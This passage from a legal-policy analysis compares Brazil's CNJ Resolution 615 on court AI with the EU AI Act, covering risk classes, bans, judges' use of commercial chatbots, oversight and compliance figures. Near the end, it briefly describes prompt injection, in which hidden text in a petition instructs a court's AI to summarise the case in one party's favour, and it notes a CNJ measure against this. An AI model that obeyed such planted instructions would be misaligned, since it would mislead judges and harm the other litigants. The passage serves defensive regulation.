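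The AI Act also withdraws the exemption from any system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a recruitment program that compares hiring decisions with past patterns. The program loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Brazil classes identifying behavioural patterns as high-risk in AR1, but excepts "low-risk or controlled situations according to objective criteria". Without those criteria, it is hard to tell how much the exception removes from the high-risk category.

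The Commission is not entirely consistent about legal search tools. In one passage, it places advanced search tools outside point 8(a), because merely retrieving information is not interpretation. In another, it treats a case-law database with natural-language search and automatic summaries as covered by point 8(a) but exempt as a narrow procedural task. The tools are not high-risk under either reading. In both its general explanation and its examples, the Commission treats a system as high-risk if it selects precedents by analysing the facts of a pending case.

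### A tool for repetitive claims

A court with thousands of passenger claims over delayed flights might buy a program with three modules. The first extracts the facts and groups similar claims, the second finds earlier rulings on similar facts, and the third proposes an outcome and drafts the text. The Commission's draft includes an almost identical system.

| Part | Resolution 615 | AI Act, as the Commission's draft reads it |
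|---|---|---|
| Grouping claims | Low-risk (BR1 or BR5) | Can qualify for the exemption as a preparatory task, if this is all the system does |
| Finding similar rulings | Low-risk (BR2) | Probably high-risk, because the search starts from the facts |
| Proposing an outcome and drafting the text | High-risk (AR4), or low-risk (BR4) if the judge has already decided the outcome | High-risk |
| The whole program | No express rule; high-risk if the program proposes outcomes | High-risk |

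The European Commission assesses the combined system if its joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A module loses its exemption if the other modules use its output. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. A provider could keep the grouping module out of the high-risk class only if it were separable and its results were not used in examining individual cases.

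Resolution 615 has no equivalent rule. The requirement to consider potential uses gives a court good reason to look at the whole program, but the court could also register three low-risk modules and argue that the judge controls the third. If the judge decides one model case and tells the program to adapt that ruling to every claim in the group, the third module is following her instructions, as BR4 requires.

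But the program, not the judge, assigned the other passengers to the group when it sorted the claims. If it missed evidence that the airline had left a passenger overnight without a hotel, it would group her with people who had suffered only a delay, and she would receive their compensation. Grouping is therefore more than a clerical task when the group determines the result. The Commission's method accounts for this risk, while under the Brazilian annex the court has to notice it for itself.

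### The bans compared

The bans in Article 10 of Resolution 615 cover systems that:

- do not allow people to review the data and proposed results, or leave the user no choice but to accept the outcome;
- assess personal traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending in the justification of judicial decisions;
- rank people by behaviour, social status or personal traits to judge the plausibility of their rights or testimony;
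- use biometric patterns to recognise emotions.

The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices under EU law. Some have no counterpart in Brazil's Article 10, such as harmful manipulation, mass collection of facial images from the internet and, since December 2026, programs that create sexual images of people without their consent. Few courts would want to do any of these. Brazil's bans are mostly wider for uses that might tempt a court.

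The AI Act and Brazil's rules differ most clearly on crime prediction. The AI Act bans predicting whether a person will offend only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. A program like COMPAS, which combines a defendant's criminal history with answers about his life, could therefore fall outside the ban. If built for judges, it would probably be high-risk under point 8(a), and the Act separately lists some police tools that assess reoffending as high-risk. In Brazil, a judge could not use such a score to justify a decision, whatever other data went into it.

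The CNJ has thus turned the Charter's strongest reservation, and its own earlier caution, into a prohibition. But the words "in the justification of judicial decisions" could be read to allow a judge to look at a reoffending score, detain the defendant and give other reasons. The purpose of the ban clearly covers that case, since a judge could otherwise avoid the ban by not mentioning the score, but the wording would have been safer without the reference to justification. The ban also covers personal profiles in labour cases.

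The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, and generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. A program that reads a witness's face for signs of stress would be banned in a Brazilian courtroom. This provision of the AI Act would not ban it in a European one, though national rules on evidence might still exclude it. Neither Brazil's rule on emotion recognition nor the AI Act's covers a program that looks for emotion only in a written statement, because written words are not biometric data. In Brazil, such a program could still fall under the ban on ranking testimony, or under AR2.

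Facial recognition is not banned in Brazil. Under AR5, using biometric identification to monitor people's behaviour is high-risk, except for duly justified public security activities. AR5 does not cover confirming one person's identity. A court needs the National Committee's permission before using a high-risk system of this kind. Resolution 332 also required permission for facial recognition, but from the CNJ itself.

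### When judges may use commercial language models

The class has an immediate effect on which products a judge may use. Article 19 of Resolution 615 allows judges and staff to use language models available on the internet to manage cases or support decisions. Courts should preferably provide the access themselves. If a court offers no AI tool tailored to judicial work, its judges and staff may take out private subscriptions, subject to several conditions:

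- users must have training in the limits and risks of the tools;
- the model may only support the judge, who must check its output;
- the company must follow data protection and intellectual property rules, and may not train on court data without express authorisation;
- users may not enter confidential documents unless the data has been anonymised at source or effective safeguards protect it;
- nobody may use the model for a banned or high-risk purpose.

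The last condition makes the boundary between BR4 and AR4 important in daily work. On the better reading of BR4, a judge may paste her own conclusions into ChatGPT and ask it to write them up clearly, if she follows the confidentiality rules. She may not paste in the parties' arguments and ask who should win. Both uses involve the same software, so a list of approved software cannot enforce the rule. The National Committee must publish a manual with examples of permitted and prohibited uses, which is probably more useful.

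Article 20 repeats the ban on high-risk purposes for external models that courts procure. A court could not, for example, buy a private company's language model to weigh evidence. Since the court makes the first classification, it has an awkward incentive to call a new tool low-risk, which reduces its work and keeps commercial models available. If it admits that its drafting program reaches legal conclusions, it may have to find another model.

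Articles 19 and 20 also leave unclear what counts as an external model. Article 19 refers to models "externally developed", which, taken literally, would include a model that a company published and a court runs on its own servers. Article 20 refers to "private or non-judiciary" models, which might not include it. The difference matters because few courts could train a large language model from scratch.

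The AI Act does not forbid external models for high-risk work. It regulates the resulting system and, once the postponed duties apply, will let a private company that meets the requirements supply it. A general chatbot whose provider never intended it for judicial work is not high-risk merely because a judge consults it. But under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is uncertain whether a judge who habitually asks a chatbot for draft rulings would be making such a change.

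CEPEJ prefers customised tools under public control, which is closer to the first part of Article 19 than to the private subscriptions the article also allows. The CNJ would also rather courts supplied the tools, but it made an exception for courts that have not done so, perhaps because judges were likely to use chatbots anyway and conditions are easier to apply to use that is allowed. The exception is defensible as a temporary measure, but Resolution 615 sets no end date for it.

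### Whether the low-risk class is too wide

Resolution 615 arguably follows international practice. It combines bans with a high-risk class, as the AI Act does, and much of its low-risk list resembles the EU's exemptions. Its support for precedent searches also fits the Charter, which encouraged better access to case law. Courts must still register low-risk tools, monitor them and periodically review their risk class, and judges must check the output of tools in every class.

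The EU comparison is also tentative because the Commission's guidelines are still a draft and the provider initially decides whether its own system is exempt. Until the postponed duties apply, a Brazilian court using a low-risk drafting program has more specific duties than a European court using the same program.

Brazil's low-risk class is too wide because it includes programs that propose a result. A judge who starts from a persuasive draft or a list of matching precedents may reach a different decision from one who starts from the case file, and a later review may not undo that influence. Brazil's rules resemble international practice mainly in structure. Brazil and the Commission separate low-risk from high-risk uses differently for drafting programs and searches based on the facts, the two tools most likely to affect a judge's reasoning.

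The CNJ could narrow the gap without making every writing aid high-risk. The National Committee must review the high-risk list at least once a year, and could use that review to clarify that AR4 covers any program that proposes an outcome, even if a judge finalises the text. The CNJ could also require courts to classify linked modules together. Transcription, formatting and drafting from a judge's own conclusions would remain low-risk, while the flight-delay program would be high-risk in Brazil as well.

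## Who checks the courts, and what follows a breach

A Brazilian court that classifies a system as high-risk takes on duties that last for the life of the system. The CNJ and a committee appointed by the CNJ oversee how the court meets them. The AI Act places more of the duties on the company that makes the system and assigns oversight to an authority outside the courts.

### A high-risk system in a Brazilian court

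A program that assesses the reliability of evidence in a civil dispute counts as high-risk. Under Article 24 of CNJ Resolution 615 (Portuguese text), a court building such a program must register it in Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for court AI, before development begins. Courts can register low-risk tools later, as long as they do so before putting them into use.

Under Article 9, courts should preferably classify a system during testing and approval. A court that does so may discover that its system is high-risk only after building it, by which time the registration deadline has passed. Courts therefore need a provisional classification at the start, which the resolution does not mention.

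Before the program goes into use, Article 13 requires the court to document it in plain language, record how far people supervised its results, and take measures against bias. The court must also use representative data, keep automatic logs and make the results explainable, but only "whenever technically possible". The National Council of Justice's English translation omits this qualification for logs, so that duty looks stricter than it is.

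Article 14 requires an impact assessment that continues throughout the system's life and follows technical requirements the National Committee sets in advance. The public should take part where possible. The Portuguese text also lets representatives of the bar association, the prosecutors and the public defenders follow the assessment and read its reports, while the translation only lists them as participants. The court publishes the conclusions on Sinapses, in a summary that may omit confidential or proprietary information.

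Article 14 does not require the court to finish a first assessment before using the program. The National Committee is supposed to ensure that every system is audited before use, but again only "whenever possible".

Article 42 requires courts to report incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the service. A court has 72 hours from identifying the incident to report it to the National Committee, with its causes and the corrective measures taken. This duty covers low-risk tools too. A leak of sealed documents clearly qualifies. An invented precedent in a signed ruling arguably harms the service, but the resolution does not settle the point, and courts may disagree about whether to report it.

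### The same system under the AI Act

In the EU, a company that supplied this program would have to check it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For AI systems used in justice, the company carries out this conformity assessment without an outside certifier. It then registers the system in an EU database, and a court that uses the system registers its use.

Under Article 27, the court must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the risks materialise. It sends the results to the supervisory authority, and a summary goes into the database. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) recommends coordinating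 the assessment with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act is firmer about timing than Brazil's rules, because it requires a court to do the assessment before using the system. Brazil gives outsiders a larger role and requires the court to keep assessing the system, whereas a European court has to update its assessment only when the relevant facts change.

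Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act requires member states to assign supervision of AI systems used in justice to their data protection authority or to another body that meets similar conditions of independence. That authority must not affect the independence of courts or interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity. It could order a company to correct a defective program but could not tell a judge what to do with a draft the program produced.

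The limit may prove wide. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held, under similar wording in data protection law, that a court was acting in its judicial capacity even when it let journalists see case documents. On that reading, a supervisor might struggle to inspect how judges use a program in pending cases, though it could still examine the product and the company.

Under the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. This deadline is longer than Brazil's 72 hours, but the report goes to a body outside the judiciary.

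Article 99 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties. Each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies, including courts, can be fined. The €15 million ceiling covers breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not of Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights assessment, so the penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national law.

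CEPEJ and UNESCO have no comparable procedure. A court that uses CEPEJ's assessment tool does not have to publish its answers or act on them, and UNESCO's recommendations to institutions are also voluntary.

### The National Committee

The National Committee, which helps the CNJ apply Resolution 615, can reclassify a court's system, order an impact assessment, set the method and minimum frequency of audits, and restrict the commercial language models that judges use under private subscriptions. The CNJ's plenary can change or overturn the committee's decisions.

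The Portuguese text originally gave the committee 14 full members and 13 alternates, although the categories it lists add up to 26 people rather than 27. In March 2026, CNJ's *Resolução nº 674* (2026) dropped the fixed numbers and increased the committee's CNJ councillors from two to three, one of whom must be responsible for personal data at the CNJ.

Only the councillors, the CNJ's auxiliary judges and staff, and judges from the courts, judicial schools and judges' associations can vote. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote, so those who represent litigants or might challenge a court's use of AI have no vote on whether its system is high-risk.

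The committee's rules of procedure, in CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166* (2026), soften this a little. A member without a vote can serve as rapporteur on a matter, with a voting member as reviewer. The committee's president can summarily dismiss some petitions, but those from the bar, prosecutors, public defenders or federal public bodies must go to the whole committee.

The voting rules also make it harder to raise a system's risk class than to lower it. Raising it takes an absolute majority of all voting members, while lowering it takes a simple majority of those present. The membership categories suggest eleven voting members. If so, moving a system into the high-risk class takes six votes, but at a meeting of six voting members, four could move it out. An order for an impact assessment also needs an absolute majority if it restricts a court's autonomy. The CNJ presumably wanted to protect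 courts from hasty interference, but rating a system's risk too low is more dangerous for litigants than rating it too high.

Government lawyers are not on the committee, although Article 12 gives them access to audit reports. CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025), the minutes of the committee's 7 November meeting, records a request from the Attorney General's Office to add government lawyers to Articles 14 and 15. The committee sent the request to a working group because it preferred to amend the resolution only once, after a period of experience with it.

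### Discipline, annulment and damages

Under Article 40, the committee monitors breaches "without a disciplinary nature" and cannot punish a judge or fine a court. It can set a deadline for correction, recommend an audit and report the matter to the competent authority.

Under the Constitution, the CNJ can discipline judges and annul unlawful administrative acts of courts, such as the purchase of a banned system. Each court also has an internal oversight office that investigates judges' conduct. Brazil's data protection authority can order a court to stop processing data unlawfully, but the data protection law does not let it fine public bodies. An appeal court can set aside a ruling that rests on an invented precedent, whether or not the judge is disciplined.

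The English translation of Brazil's rules says that judges who take out private AI subscriptions must report their use to the "local Judicial Oversight Office". Under the Portuguese text, they need only inform their own court, which then passes the information to the National Committee. A judge who relied on the translation might mistake this monitoring requirement for a duty to report herself to the disciplinary authorities.

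Brazil's and CEPEJ's positions on liability are compatible because they deal with different matters. Resolution 615 makes the judge fully responsible for a decision that generative AI helped to produce, including the information in it. This stops her from blaming the program and supports disciplining her if she did not check its work. It does not make her pay for every error, because Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure makes judges personally liable mainly for intent or fraud. CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines deal with damage, for which they say the State should be liable.

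A litigant who lost money would normally have to sue the State, and Brazilian courts have traditionally awarded compensation for judicial acts only where a law provides for it. The litigant would be better off under CEPEJ's approach. The AI Act has no rules on compensation.

### Objections to the CNJ's role

Some critics doubt that the CNJ may regulate court AI without a statute. The best reply is that in 2008 the Supreme Federal Court upheld the CNJ's ban on nepotism in the courts, although no specific statute supported it. The court reasoned that the CNJ can derive general rules from the Constitution's principles of public administration. That reasoning fits rules on registration, audits and procurement well.

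The reply is weaker for rules on court procedure and on private companies. Only Congress can legislate on court procedure, so a CNJ rule giving litigants a new way to contest AI results would be open to challenge. That may help explain why Resolution 615 mentions contestability without creating a procedure for it. Article 16 also requires companies whose platforms directly affect Brazilian courts to obey Brazilian judicial decisions. Companies already have to obey those decisions, but an administrative council cannot create such a duty for companies in general. The resolution relies on contract clauses and reports to other authorities to enforce this.

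The rules are more than advice because the CNJ and other authorities can impose sanctions, but those powers suit a serious breach by one judge better than a court's failure to fill in a form. For everyday compliance, the CNJ relies more on incentives. Resolution 615 mentions awards and priority for funding, and the committee has discussed linking AI monitoring to the CNJ's prize for courts and its index of technology management.

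The judiciary also supervises itself. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) links impact assessments to the limits of judicial self-regulation. The usual defence of self-supervision is that government supervision could threaten judges' independence, which is a real concern in Brazil because the government is a party to a great many cases. The CNJ also has members who are not judges, since the Constitution reserves six of its fifteen seats for lawyers, prosecutors and citizens chosen by Congress.

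The CNJ could give public defenders and civil society members a vote without giving up independence from the government or letting them intervene in pending cases. The AI Act goes further and uses an outside supervisor. It limits that supervision to protect judicial work, but nobody has yet tested the limit on court AI.

Another worry is that the CNJ's rules steer judges' reasoning. The CNJ cannot decide cases, but it can influence which programs judges use, and its low-risk list includes tools for making case law more uniform. If many courts adopted the same search tool, its ranking of precedents could affect thousands of rulings without any judge agreeing to a change in the law. Under Resolution 615, no output binds a judge. This protects her right to disagree with a result but does little about precedents that the program never showed her. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que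 o juiz vê?*, argue that the resolution still does not control decisive stages of judging. This is a reason to audit search tools more closely, but Brazil's low-risk class makes such audits less likely.

### What courts have done so far

The National Committee started work after Resolution 615 had already taken effect. CNJ's *Portaria nº 270* (2025), dated 27 August 2025, appointed its members, and the committee began work on 30 September, according to CNJ's *Ata N. 2349177* (2025).

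In November 2025 it sent courts two questionnaires. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) reports 51 courts' answers about their general arrangements. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) covers 157 projects in 43 courts, and 92 of those projects were already in regular use.

| Duty under Resolution 615 | What courts reported in late 2025 |
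|---|---|
| Register AI systems in Sinapses | 51 of 157 projects registered, 42 to follow soon, 21 with no plan to register |
| Classify each system by risk | 108 low-risk, 6 high-risk, 40 not yet assessed |
| Assess the impact of high-risk systems | 2 projects listed an impact assessment |
| Log generative AI in judicial acts automatically | 16 of the 33 courts that did not answer "not applicable" |
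| Publish reports on AI systems | 13 of 157 projects had public performance reports |

Courts still had about four months to adapt their existing projects, so these figures do not prove breaches. Much remained to be done, however, as courts reported full compliance with the resolution for only 56 projects. The data are rough, because courts assessed themselves and IT staff completed most of the general questionnaires. One project was listed as "medium" risk, a class that does not exist in Resolution 615. CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of the committee's meeting of 5 December, counts 55 projects in Sinapses rather than 51.

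Courts said that 56 of their 157 projects generated text such as draft orders and judgments, but they rated only six of the 157 as high-risk. At least 50 text-generating projects therefore had a lower rating or none. Many of these may be harmless, but the figures are consistent with the concern that courts can too easily classify drafting programs as low-risk.

Sinapses is part of the problem because the CNJ designed it to store, train and distribute models, which suits a court that builds its own classifier better than one that buys access to Gemini or ChatGPT. At the December meeting, the committee discussed a "Sinapses 2.0" that would hold technical and governance information on both purchased systems and those built in-house, with continuous updates instead of yearly surveys. The project already had a technical team and a budget.

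The adaptation period ended in March 2026. Since then the CNJ has changed the committee's membership and issued its rules of procedure. On 9 June 2026 the CNJ (2026) adopted a technical note on *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions to an AI system inside a document. For example, a party could put invisible text in a petition telling the court's program to summarise the case in that party's favour. The note, based on the committee's first technical statement, proposes measures to prevent, detect and audit such attacks.

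These steps concern the committee's organisation and one security risk, and do not show whether courts met the March deadline. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports newer CNJ data showing that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI. Disclosure is optional, so this is not a breach, but it makes the internal logs more important. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual from Rio de Janeiro's judicial school that accepts AI at almost every stage of preparing a decision and reminds judges that the log is compulsory. In late 2025, about half of the courts to which the logging question applied had no such log in operation.

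In its June 2026 report, CEPEJ found that European countries had not yet set up systematic ways to collect and analyse data on the impact of court AI. AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but CEPEJ had so far seen no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. CEPEJ's public catalogue lists 176 tools, mostly European, and 33 of the 51 added in 2025 support decisions. The catalogue depends largely on information from a network of national contacts, so it is less complete than a compulsory register should be.

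Brazil now counts its projects more thoroughly than that, but it has not measured their impact either. Only 32 of the 157 projects regularly tracked any performance indicators. Those indicators might show that a program saves time, but not whether more of the rulings made with it survive appeal or whether it treats poorer litigants worse.

### Bill 2338/2023

A general AI law could give the CNJ's rules a stronger legal basis. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on it in 2025.

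The Senate's version classifies systems that help judicial authorities investigate facts and apply the law as high-risk if they endanger individual freedoms or the democratic rule of law. It excludes systems for administrative work. This wording is closer to the AI Act than to the CNJ's annex, and it could make some drafting programs that courts now call low-risk count as high-risk. But whether a program endangers freedoms is open to dispute, particularly for programs used in routine civil claims.

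The bill would also give people affected by high-risk systems the right to receive an explanation, contest a result and have a person review it. The right to contest a result would be the largest change for litigants. Because the bill would be a statute, it would also answer much of the objection to the CNJ's authority.

The bill's effect on supervision is less certain. The Senate's version places the data protection authority at the centre of a national system in which sector regulators keep their own roles. The CNJ would probably claim the role of sector regulator for the courts, so the judiciary would still supervise itself, though under standards set by Congress.
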